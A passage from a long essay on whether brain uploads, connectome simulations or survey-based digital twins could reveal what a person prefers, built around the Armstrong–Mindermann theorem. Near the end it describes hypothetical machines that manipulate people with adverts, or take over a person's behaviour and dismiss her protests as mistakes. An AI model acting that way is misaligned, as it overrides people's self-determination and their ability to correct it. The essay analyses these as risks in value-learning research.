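The map of the male fly prompted another round of demonstrations in September 2026, including a fly brain that seemed to play the video game Beat Saber. Because this map includes the nerve cord, a simulation could in principle send its own motor signals to the body. But Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could locate did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had learned one piece of music and failed on others. Mineault considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

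### What the wiring leaves out

A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not the exact strength of each synapse, its delay, or the electrical properties of the two neurons. Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in their model by treating all neurons alike, and some of the model's errors result from what the connectome omits.

Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, but has no such effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a second cell, which in turn inhibits the cells that drive feeding, so activating Phantom should release the feeding circuit. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting the second cell changes nothing. The map included the wiring but not the background activity that this effect depends on.

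Another cell type, Usnea, strongly affects feeding in real flies but not in the model. When the team blocked a gene needed to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Neuropeptides are signalling molecules that can spread beyond the synapse and affect distant cells, and the model does not include them.

Chemical signals like these are one reason the worm remains a hard test. Biologists mapped its 302 neurons decades ago, but Shiu and colleagues cite experiments in which the anatomical connections did not predict well how activity spreads between neurons. According to Bradley and Saad, researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole worm brain, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours.

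A model with one fitted number does well on parts of a fly's brain, while models of the much smaller worm have been less successful. A commenter on the critique of Eon suggested that size is the reason. In a system of a hundred neurons, each cell may have a specialised job, so a model has to get every one right. Among a hundred thousand neurons, individual cells are more interchangeable and the pattern of connections matters more. If that is correct, larger brains might be easier to copy approximately than the results from the worm suggest. The conjecture is reasonable, but the worm model faces a harder test, because critics ask it to reproduce a whole animal, while the fly model has passed tests on two well-chosen circuits.

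There is also reason to expect that the fly's success won't carry over to people. Mineault notes that flies have very similar brains and that their wiring drives much of their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Researchers can therefore learn a lot about other flies from one fly's map. But Anna's memory of her father's cough is not in anyone else's wiring, and finding it would require accurate measurements of the synaptic strengths in her own brain, or of whatever else stores the memory. A simulation of her brain would also need the rules by which those strengths change to learn anything new.

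A good test would check for something that only one individual had learned. A participant in *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue from 2023, suggested teaching a worm where to forage, uploading it, and seeing whether the upload remembered. A general model of worms would fail this test even if it reproduced crawling well.

### Whether to understand the brain first

The neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks nobody will upload a brain without first working out what its parts are for. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (Byrnes, 2023), he contrasts two kinds of code. The first is an enormous list of numbered neurons, with the properties and connections of each. The second, which is the only kind he expects to work, resembles an unusually complicated machine-learning program, with readable algorithms, variables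 called "value function" or "prediction error", and large tables of numbers taken from one person's brain.

His main argument is that researchers find mistakes in a model by knowing what result it should produce. During suckling, a group of neurons releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin together every few minutes, which causes milk to flow. This behaviour is easy to describe, but explaining it from the properties of the individual neurons took decades, because the cells turned out to coordinate through chemicals released from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. The researchers could keep correcting their models only because they knew what the result should look like. Someone who simulates a brain without knowing what each part does may not notice that a part is wrong, or know what to measure next.

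Several of Byrnes's other examples involve slow processes. In one, an animal that feels sick a few hours after eating a new food learns to avoid it, but doesn't learn this if the sickness comes after a few minutes or a few days. One proposed mechanism involves two molecular changes that begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who recorded the neurons involved on the assumption that only the last few seconds matter would leave out part of the state, in the sense used earlier, and get data that made no sense.

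Byrnes quotes an opposing argument from Robin Hanson, who says that brains evolved to process signals robustly. The physical quantities that carry the signals should therefore be fairly isolated from everything else in the cell, as they are in the ear and the eye, for which engineers have built artificial replacements. If so, researchers could characterise each kind of neuron separately and assemble the brain from the results, which would be much easier if there were only a few kinds. Byrnes doubts that there are so few, citing a junction in the thalamus where three neurons meet instead of two, with one of them wired backwards. He suspects that there are about as many odd components as functional circuits, in which case ignoring function saves no work.

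In the dialogue on his plan, davidad takes a position between these two. He argues that because people react quickly, individual neurons must respond even faster, which leaves chemicals time to diffuse only across a synapse. The rest of the signalling must be electrical, and therefore happens at cell membranes. So a scan should record the membranes, the synapses and the density of the many proteins in them that shape electrical signals. Researchers would grow small pieces of human neural tissue, record their activity, scan them, and train a model to predict the activity from the scan. They would then apply the same model to a scan of a whole brain.

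He estimated a chance of about 70% that these proteins would be an obstacle, and about 30% that the glial cells would be. Cost is another obstacle. His method expands the tissue elevenfold in each direction so that the details can be resolved with ordinary light. A brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres would expand to about 1.9 cubic metres, and one microscope scanning 10⁻¹⁴ cubic metres per second would take 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds to image it. Finishing in ten years would require about 600,000 microscopes, which would cost $120 billion at $200,000 each. If the shape and size of cells and synapses turned out to predict the protein densities, X-ray imaging could be used instead, with about $3 billion of equipment.

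A reader objected that the argument from speed covers only quick reactions. Most of what people care about takes minutes or longer, and may depend on changes in the synapses. The dialogue's open questions include whether an upload could form new memories. If it couldn't, this would be a serious defect for Anna, since every plan to have her reflect on what she wants requires her to remember her earlier thoughts.

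The most radical alternative needs no detailed neuroscience. A commenter on Byrnes's essay, who had worked on what his group called "Lo-Fi Uploading", argued that a system's inputs and outputs indirectly encode the computation that turns one into the other. He proposed filling a mouse's surroundings with cameras and sensors, building a matching virtual laboratory, and training a neural network to control a virtual mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network would learn to predict the first one's parameters from brain scans. He compared this to how AI models already acquire part of what human vision does by learning from human descriptions of pictures.

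In the dialogue, the host asked about training a large model to predict neural activity the way language models predict words. MIRI's Lisa Thiergart suspected it might be feasible with enough data, but worried that the result could match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Another participant agreed that recordings of neurons reveal more about the underlying process than words do, but saw the same risk. Researchers could deduce what the brain will do from a scan of the physical causes, whereas a model trained on recordings has to extrapolate from a pattern.

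There is some evidence that such guesses can go beyond the training data. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching natural films. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns absent from its training data. This is encouraging for vision over short periods. Brunton's walking worm-fly is a reason for caution about models of whole-body behaviour, because training can produce convincing behaviour whatever the network inside looks like.

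I find Byrnes persuasive on the difficulty of correcting a model that nobody understands, though the dispute is partly about how good a copy has to be. An opaque copy of Anna could only be run and questioned, while code with a labelled value function would at least give an extraction procedure a place to start, even if the label might be misleading. Byrnes would prefer the opaque copy to be possible, because people could easily modify a readable one into something dangerous. Both sides agree that the first step is to map a human brain.

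### Reconstructing people from their answers

Other researchers build models of individuals from what they say, without using brain data. Park and colleagues used an AI to interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and gave each transcript to a language model that answered questions as that person. In the first version of the study, from 2024, the models matched people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of her answers, a model that gets 68% right scores 0.85. On economic games, in which people share or entrust money, a similar ratio based on correlations was 0.66.

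Dividing a model's accuracy by people's own consistency is fair, since even a perfect copy would sometimes disagree with the original. But a high ratio doesn't mean that the model has captured the individual. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a question and repeat their answers 90% of the time. A model that answers "yes" for everybody scores 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, without using any information about individuals.

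Toubia and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset, Twin-2K-500, that makes such comparisons easier. They asked 2,058 Americans more than 500 questions over four sessions, covering personality, reasoning, economic preferences and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. The last session repeated some of the earlier experiments. Language models given a person's other answers predicted their answers to the repeated experiments with about 72% accuracy, compared with about 82% for the person's own earlier answers, a ratio of 0.88.

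A later study by much of the same team had less favourable results. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from this panel and with their simulated twins, and compared 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was about 0.2. Adding the personal data improved accuracy only modestly over a language model given no information about the individual. The two sets of results are compatible, because a model can get most answers right by predicting what people in general say, while doing poorly at telling one person from another. Telling people apart matters more for defining what Anna wants, because the definition has to distinguish her from Ben.

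Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a model of human choice, by further training a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Given a description of the task and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next one. For participants who were not in its training data, its average error was 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. This error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so these figures correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%. Centaur also did well when the experimenters changed a task's cover story or structure.

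Critics dispute that this makes it a model of the mind. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025) removed the description of the task and found that Centaur still predicted choices fairly well in some experiments. It may have learned statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice, that it can use without understanding the task. These results don't undermine its accuracy on ordinary trials, but they show that a model can predict people's choices well using a different process from theirs.

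None of these designs would detect Ben's polite falsehood about smoking. His simulated twin would repeat it in the follow-up survey and be scored as accurate, but would probably be wrong about the pill.

Researchers could make the test harder by predicting what people do after their circumstances change. For example, they could build a twin of Anna from her answers in January, give her nicotine patches in February, and compare what she does with the twin's predictions. Success over many such changes would be good evidence that the twin captures her policy in new situations. To learn whether the twin reaches its answers the same way she does, researchers would have to interfere with the processes inside both. They can do this freely in the twin but hardly at all in Anna.

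## Why a complete program does not settle what a person prefers

Suppose the work described so far succeeds. Researchers have a perfect upload of Anna, they agree on its boundary and level of description, and they have picked one program from the several that her brain may run. They still have to explain what about that program makes it true that she wants to stop smoking.

### Whether physics contains preferences

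In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, an online discussion that Wei Dai started, Mitchell Porter argued that no physical description can settle what a person prefers, because the physical description of the world contains no preferences, wants or utility functions. He held that attributing a preference to a physical system is an interpretation, just like saying that a brain state is about Paris. He added that decision theory can't settle the question either, because it starts from given goals and works out what follows from them.

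The premise is true but doesn't prove much by itself. A list of particles doesn't include temperature either, yet a physicist can calculate a temperature from the particles' motion, because physicists agree on how to define it. Porter's argument also needs the premise that no similar definition is available for preferences.

One participant tried to define a person's preferences by working backwards from utility functions. Engineers know in principle how to turn a utility function into a physical object, by writing an AI that pursues it and then describing the hardware. One could therefore compare a given brain with every possible implementation of every utility function and look for a match. No human brain would match a well-made AI, so the participant included flawed implementations, but saw that two utility functions might then match the same brain, each with its own set of flaws. Choosing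 between them would require a theory of which implementation is more flawed. Another commenter in the thread noted that what counts as a bias in one agent can be a heuristic in another.

Others thought some cases were clear. A thermostat behaves almost exactly like a device that compares the actual temperature with a desired one, so it seems fair to say it aims at the desired temperature. The proposed general test was to draw a boundary around a system, compare what happens to its surroundings with and without it, and see whether the difference looks like optimisation towards some state.

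Even with the thermostat, knowing exactly how it works does not settle what its goal is. Suppose somebody sets it to 20°C and puts a candle next to its sensor, so the heating stays off and the room cools to 15°C. We could say that its goal is a warm room and the candle made it fail, or that its goal is a warm sensor and it succeeded. No further measurement of the device would tell us which description is right. We prefer the first because people buy thermostats to heat rooms, but Anna was not acquired for a purpose that we could use to choose between descriptions of what she prefers.

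### One policy and every possible preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what people want from what they do. These methods usually assume that people choose the best action, with or without some random error. But real people make systematic mistakes, so a method has to infer both what a person wants and how that person goes wrong in pursuing it.

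The theorem represents what a person wants by a reward function R, which gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy π. All of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes belong to the planner. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if

p(R) = π

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the world responds to each action. The observer can therefore predict everything the person would do, so more observation can't help.

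The first result is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, there is a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. If R gives the highest reward to eating gravel, this planner still returns Anna's actual policy, and the planner and R together describe her as someone who most wants to eat gravel but never does.

This ignorance can lead a machine to choose badly. Suppose it must hand someone tea or coffee, and either drink might be worth anything from −1 to 1 to that person, so the worst mistake loses 2. If the machine tosses a fair coin, its expected loss can't exceed 1, and no other method has a lower maximum. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst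 possible loss.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

Scientists choose among the endless theories that fit their data by preferring simple ones, so they would probably dismiss the gravel explanation as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this method doesn't work here, because some absurd pairs, which they call degenerate, are very simple. The first three rows of the table list the degenerate pairs, and the last two compare a sensible account of Anna with its reverse.

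| Pair | Planner | Reward | Why Anna lit the cigarette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wanted exactly that |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | It was the one thing she didn't want |
| Indifferent | Returns her policy and ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and this is just how she moves |
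| Sensible | Pursues her aims but gives in to cravings | High for a life without cigarettes | A craving got the better of her |
| Sensible, reversed | The sensible planner, applied to the reward with its sign changed | Low for a life without cigarettes | She wants to smoke, and her planner pursues the opposite of her aims |

To compare pairs, the theorem measures the length of the shortest program that produces each one. Let K(p, R) be that length for the sensible pair. Applying p to R gives Anna's policy, and a few more lines of code turn her policy into any of the degenerate pairs. So

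K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is the length of those few lines. If the sensible pair took 10 million bits and the extra lines took 300, no degenerate pair would need more than 10,000,300 bits. The same applies to every other compatible pair, so the degenerate ones are always within c bits of the shortest.

The reversed pair needs only two changes of sign, which cancel out. If −p is the planner that changes the sign of a reward function and then applies p, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Simplicity therefore gives no real reason to think that Anna wants a long life instead of a short one.

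"Within c bits" is a weaker result than it sounds, however, because the universal prior makes a pair that is even 10 bits shorter much more probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to describe Anna's policy, it could still be much more probable than the degenerate pairs. It is less likely to have such an advantage over its reverse, since a programmer could equally well have written Anna's reward as a cost and had the planner minimize it. To show that the degenerate pairs are more probable than the sensible pair, one also has to show that the sensible pair is considerably longer.

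Mindermann and Armstrong argue for this but don't prove it. The version they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2018 states it as a conjecture and gives three arguments for it. First, a sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and a sensible pair would have to specify the size of that effect for each person and each kind of goods. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Their judgements differ between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person when the order of the questions changes. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

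The second argument supports the conjecture only if there are many disagreements. Choosing one of a million rival accounts of Anna takes 20 bits, which might be less than c. But if a sensible account requires a thousand separate yes-or-no decisions about which of her habits are mistakes, those decisions add 1,000 bits to a description of her policy, which makes the account far more complex than the degenerate pairs.

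A participant in a later online discussion doubted the conjecture because dividing a system into parts often shortens its description. For example, hockey teams change ends for the second period. A direct description of the players' movements has to be rewritten at that point, but a description that includes each team's aim of scoring needs only the new location of the goals. Armstrong answered that the division that gives the shortest description probably won't be the one that separates preferences from everything else, though he agreed that the question needed empirical work. If the hockey example is typical of people, the sensible pair might be fairly short after all, but its reverse would be about as short.

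Other measures of simplicity run into similar trouble. Counting running time as well as length would penalize the fully rational planner, which has to consult a copy of Anna's policy for every action it considers, but not the indifferent planner, which consults the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit a patchwork that treats Anna as fully rational in some situations and indifferent in the rest. The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the one-character name "0", but they would have to know which pair was sensible already.

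### Tea, coffee and a missing number

The problem is easier to see with a single choice. Suppose Ben picks tea over coffee 80% of the time, and that his planner follows a standard model of noisy choice. If P is the probability that he picks tea, then

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × d

where β is his rationality and d is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee. A large positive β means that he nearly always takes the drink he prefers, and β = 0 means that he chooses at random. For Ben, P / (1 − P) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so β × d = ln 4, or about 1.39. Every pair of numbers with that product fits equally well:

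| Rationality β | Tea minus coffee, d | What the pair says about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | He slightly prefers tea and chooses carefully |
| 1 | 1.39 | He prefers tea and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | He loves tea and hardly pays attention |
| −1 | −1.39 | He prefers coffee and tends to pick the worse drink |

The data do rule out random choice, because Ben would pick each drink half the time if β were 0. But a helper who accepted the last row would bring him coffee.

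If Ben also picks tea over water 90% of the time, then β times the difference between tea and water is ln 9, or about 2.20. The difference between tea and water is therefore about 1.6 times the difference between tea and coffee, whatever β is. Researchers could offer him a thousand drinks and work out the size of every difference relative to the others, but they still wouldn't know β or even its sign.

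If we assume that β is positive, we learn the order in which Ben ranks the drinks. Only the scale of his preferences remains unknown, because we don't know the size of β. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this harmless because changing the scale doesn't change the ranking. But the scale matters to someone who has one pot of tea and wants to know whether Ben or Anna would enjoy it more.

A positive β is a normative assumption, meaning that it is a premise about what counts as an error or a true preference and can't be established by observation alone. This one is so plausible that most people wouldn't notice making it, but others are more controversial. Suppose Ben picks tea over coffee 80% of the time while a poster advertising tea hangs above his kettle, and 35% of the time after someone takes it down. With β = 1, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.62, so the poster adds about 2. One account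 is that Ben prefers coffee and the poster biases him. Another is that he prefers tea whenever he has just seen a picture of it. Both accounts predict the same choices with and without the poster, but they differ on which drink a helper should bring him while it is up.

Researchers do infer preferences and biases together when they specify in advance which biases to look for. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, estimated people's preferences along with two specific faults, short-sighted planning and discounting the near future too steeply. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to an observer who knows nothing about the planner. These researchers had already assumed that discounting the near future steeply is a fault rather than a preference.

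### Opening the program

The theorem concerns policies, so someone who could inspect the whole program might be better able to infer the person's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix about a poker player called Alice. She has a full house, which beats any hand that Bob could plausibly hold except one with the last two tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls when she could have folded. If she is judging by the cards, she expects to win and is calling for the money. If she is judging by Bob's manner, she expects to lose and is calling because she wants him to win, perhaps because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego. Her call fits both preferences, although they are opposites in this hand.

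One version of her code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The other estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The appendix concludes that her algorithm may reveal a preference that her call does not, provided that variables with names like "probability of winning" mean what they seem to mean, but nobody has labelled the variables in a brain.

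If we erase the names from the second version, we are left with a number that falls as Bob gets more confident and a rule that Alice calls when the number is below one half. The number could be Alice's chance of winning, in which case she takes Bob's confidence as a sign of strength and calls because she wants to lose. It could also be Bob's chance of winning, in which case she takes his confidence for a bluff and calls because she wants to win. Both readings fit every state of the program. An investigator might choose between them by assuming that people's beliefs are mostly true and checking whether confident players usually have good cards. That assumption would be reasonable, but it would come from the investigator rather than the program.

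Armstrong later divided the problem into two steps, inferring a program from behaviour and then assigning labels such as "belief" and "preference" to its parts. He thought that simplicity was a good guide for the first step but failed for the second. Suppose a program has a module for beliefs, a module for preferences, and one that selects actions using both. Someone could swap the first two labels without changing the wiring, or redraw the borders so that the action selector takes in nearly everything and the other two modules are just wires leading into it. The redrawn division is the indifferent pair again, and it is simpler than a sensible division because describing it doesn't require specifying where the real borders lie.

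He thinks it would help to require more of anything labelled a "preference". We might insist that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that sudden changes of preference usually accompany personal crises, or that shouting and a red face are signs of anger. Each requirement rules out some labellings. The first would favour Anna's resolve, which has lasted for years, over her craving, which comes and goes within an hour. But it would also count a stubborn false belief as a preference, so one requirement is not enough.

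A reader of Armstrong's work objected that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain that information. Armstrong replied that people have a theory of mind, a capacity to attribute goals and mistakes to themselves and others. Somebody would have to define this capacity for an AI or show it where in the brain to look. With access to the inside of the brain, the AI would probably need fewer labels, though still some. The reader then realized that his method would have to specify which part of the program "feels like" having values, which is a similar problem.

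The objection still has some force, because Anna's upload contains the machinery that allows her to say she wants to quit, which is surely good evidence about her preference. But Ben's upload also contains machinery that makes him say he wants to quit, so somebody has to decide which reports express a preference and which are only polite.

There may also be no part of the brain that corresponds to a preference. Another participant suggested that a program might have parameters a, b, c and d, and that a person's preference might be some function of them that the program never calculates. Only an onlooker would calculate it, as physicists calculate a temperature, but physicists know which function to use and the onlooker would not.

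### How much has to be assumed

Since observation can't supply the normative assumptions, one might fear that people would have to write down human values by hand, which is what the whole proposal was meant to avoid. Armstrong's reply is that the assumption that picks out a preference can be much shorter than the preference. He imagined a rule that scans an agent's source code for two things:

1. a component that takes a history of events and returns a number
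2. a component that takes the first component and the history so far, and returns an action

If the code demonstrably chooses all its actions by running the second component on the first, the rule returns the first component as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward function that is zero everywhere. The rule might be only a page long, even if the reward function it finds is vastly longer.

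No program can check these conditions for all possible code, although a program can check them for many well-organised examples. A human brain would fail the check, so under this rule people would have no preferences. Armstrong offered the rule only to show that a short rule can identify a complicated preference, and he hoped for a longer one that would work for human brains.

Even the simple rule can go wrong. Plenty of software assigns a cost to each outcome and picks the action with the lowest cost. Such a program has both components, so the rule would return the cost as the reward and get the preferences backwards. A programmer could fix this by adding a line that checks whether the second component maximizes or minimizes. But a version of the rule that always returned the wrong sign would be just as short as the corrected one. A short normative assumption is practical to write down,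 but people need some reason other than its length to think it is right.

A related reply is that the extraction procedure has to work only for humans. It can fail for worms or poker software, so its designers can build in facts about people, such as which brain regions respond to pain. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns agents whose rationality is completely unknown. It also fits Mindermann and Armstrong's observation that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, people must share some normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A procedure that reproduced those assumptions would judge a person's preferences at least as well as a perceptive friend does.

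Some researchers hope for a general theory of how to infer values. In another discussion, one participant imagined a cooperative alien species with its own values and biases. Thousands of brilliant people who studied these aliens for generations would presumably come to understand what they value, and could then do the same for other species. The participant compared this to discovering physical laws, for which a mathematical theory of inference exists, and argued that a theory for values should also be possible. Christiano wasn't convinced. He didn't think that his own behaviour, let alone an alien's, was well represented by any map from states of affairs to how much he liked them. He was willing to assume very powerful methods of inference, but he thought nobody had stated clearly what those methods should infer. The human scientists in the example would bring their own assumptions about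 error, and might understand the aliens partly for that reason.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's own plan, in which a researcher would start by collecting "partial preferences". These are simple comparisons of the form "A is better than B", recorded together with the mental model the person was using at the time. For example, when Anna imagines herself at sixty, she might think that breathing easily is better than having smoked. The procedure then sorts these comparisons by level, so that preferences about preferences come first, and combines them into one utility function over possible histories of the world. The plan relies on normative assumptions at every stage, but they are explicit, so people can argue about them.

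### What researchers have proved since

Most later work fixes the planner in advance, but even then it can recover only part of the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, for an agent with the same kind of noisy choice rule as Ben, the logarithm of the observed policy is itself a reward function that reproduces the behaviour. For Ben this gives tea a reward of ln 0.8 = −0.22 and coffee ln 0.2 = −1.61. The difference is 1.39, so with β = 1 he picks tea 80% of the time. This reward function closely resembles the one in the fully rational pair, since both reward him for whatever he already tends to do.

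When choices have consequences over time, there is a further ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a result that goes back to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Even if researchers know the choice rule, how the world responds to actions, and how much the person discounts the future, they can't distinguish a reward r from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and Φ is any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. The added terms change the timing of the rewards but not which actions are best.

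For example, suppose there is no discounting, Φ is 5 when Anna is inside a café and 0 when she is outside, and she always ends the day outside. The altered reward gives her 5 points for walking in and takes away 5 for walking out. These cancel over each visit, so her choices stay the same. Now suppose the café door gets stuck. Under the altered reward, each attempt to walk in still earns 5 points, and she never loses them because she never gets inside. A machine that tried to maximize this reward for her would encourage her to push at the door all day. It would not do so under the original reward, even though no observation could have distinguished the two rewards before the door stuck.

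*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general sets of states and actions and adds that rewards in situations the agent never reaches can be almost anything. Observing the same person in several environments reduces the ambiguity. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a proof from 2022 shows that if the environments differ enough in how they respond to actions, the recovered reward will carry over to new environments, even though researchers can't fully identify it. Watching Anna at both working and broken doors would expose the bonus for walking in, but not whether her planner pursues her reward or avoids it.

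Beliefs are uncertain as well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how far an observer can infer an agent's model of the world from its behaviour, and so predict what it will do when circumstances change. Behaviour only partly determines that model. Ben might choose tea because he prefers it to coffee or because he thinks the coffee is stale. If somebody opens a fresh packet of coffee tomorrow, his choice will depend on which reason he had.

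Some researchers have responded by aiming for less than the exact reward. For games between several agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour, but still assumes that the players are approximately optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) drops the assumption of an optimal demonstrator and works with a set of feasible rewards. Reporting a set is sensible, but a machine that has to act needs a way to choose when the rewards in the set favour different actions.

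*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that learning a reward from people's comparisons can produce useful policies, although the comparisons only partly determine the reward. It also cautions that optimising this reward isn't an analysis of anyone's welfare unless there is a separate reason to interpret it that way. A useful policy may be enough for a company that wants a chatbot to give answers people like. Someone who wants to define what Anna wants also needs a reason for that interpretation, and none of these results provides one without assumptions about the planner.

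### How anyone would know that an extraction was wrong

Suppose a team chooses its normative assumptions, runs its procedure on a scan, and gets a result the person rejects. The software tester mentioned earlier thought this would happen often. He argued that a machine would have to question people as well as scan them, at least for the first ten thousand scans, and that nobody would trust the scans over introspection until decades of experience had shown that the scans gave better results.

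Nesov told the tester to assume a perfect working simulation of himself. The tester replied that he usually takes a proposal less seriously when it involves magic. He was asking about quality control, and a perfect simulation doesn't show that the software analysing it has no bugs. Nesov held that the machine has to give predictably better answers even where the person disagrees, and that some of the questions can't be put to a human at all, so he wanted to rely on theory and use tests only as spot checks. He admitted he had no idea what kind of system could do this.

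Spot checks can give a theory of this kind limited support. If 1% of a machine's reports were wrong, 300 randomly chosen checks would catch at least one error about 95% of the time. But each check needs an independent way to find the right answer. Somebody can check a report that Anna would take the pill by offering it to her. A report that her craving is a mistake and not a preference can only be compared with what Anna or an observer thinks, and the machine is supposed to be able to correct both of them.

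Another participant in the discussion of alien values regarded this as one of the main reasons to avoid extraction. People soon find out when a model predicts behaviour badly, but they would have no way to find out that a procedure for extracting values was wrong, so its designers would have to get the whole of cognitive science right at the first attempt. This feedback is missing because, by the theorem, a sensible pair and its reverse make the same predictions about everything Anna will ever do, so no experiment on her behaviour can distinguish them.

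Researchers can partly test a procedure for extracting preferences on artificial agents. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Wei Dai described a simple imaginary agent and asked people who hoped to extract preferences what their procedures would return for it and whether the result would match their intuitions. Programmers could also write thousands of agents with known rewards and deliberate flaws, remove the labels from the code, and count how often a procedure recovers what they wrote. A procedure that failed would not be worth trying on people, while passing would show that the procedure shares the programmers' idea of a flaw, at least for agents that programmers know how to write.

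The danger grows if the machine can change the person it is studying. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. Their formalism can represent the machine as overriding the person's behaviour while the person's reward stays the same. But it can also represent the person as a rational shopper who enjoys different things after seeing an advertisement, and the purchases fit both descriptions.

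Even with the correct reward, a machine might still take control of a person's behaviour. Suppose the procedure correctly finds that Anna wants a life without cigarettes, and that her own choices achieve 60% of what is possible by that standard. A machine that only maximises her reward would take control of her behaviour to achieve 100%. If Anna protested, the machine could attribute her protest to the planner and count it as another of her mistakes. The paper acknowledges that its formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.

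## Whose preferences count when parts of one mind disagree

So far we have treated Anna's craving as either part of what she wants or a fault in how she pursues it. It might instead belong to a part of her mind that has its own aims. An extraction procedure would then have to choose between the parts' aims or combine them.

*A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (Wei Dai, December 2009) proposes a toy agent that makes this choice explicit. The agent has a hidden part (the "master"), which stands for the unconscious mind, and an acting part (the "slave"), which stands for the conscious mind. The hidden part wants health, sex, status and power, but it cannot act. It can only give the acting part pleasure or pain and rewrite its goals. The acting part wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the hidden part has made it want. It normally doesn't know that anything is steering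 it.

Dai's example is a number theorist who loves mathematics for its own sake until he suddenly comes to see it as a waste of time and goes into politics and philanthropy. The hidden part of his mind has rewritten his goals because politics now offers more status. He is sincere before and after the change. The model also explains why some people seek power for altruistic reasons and drop the altruism once their power is secure. It leaves out weakness of will, so it fits the number theorist better than Anna.

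### Three rules for the number theorist

Suppose the hidden part rewrites his goals on Monday night, and a machine can arrange one of four futures for him. Each part scores the futures from 0 to 10. The scores here are invented.

| Future | Hidden part | Acting part, Monday | Acting part, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiet post with endless time for number theory | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A famous prize for a proof | 7 | 9 | 1 |
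| A seat in government | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| A fortune to give away anonymously | 0 | 0 | 10 |

One rule treats the agent as a whole and regards the acting part's goals as means to the hidden part's ends. Under this rule, the man wants the seat in government on both days. Dai argues for the rule on the grounds that every mind contains subroutines with subgoals, and nobody counts those subgoals among the mind's true preferences. The result is stable, but the man would sincerely reject it on Monday, and on Tuesday he would deny that he wanted the seat for its status. Yudkowsky left the killing of Steve out of Fred's volition because Fred himself believed that hatred never justifies killing. That standard seems to favour the number theorist's own account of what he wants, but in his case the hidden part may have produced the beliefs by which he judges himself.

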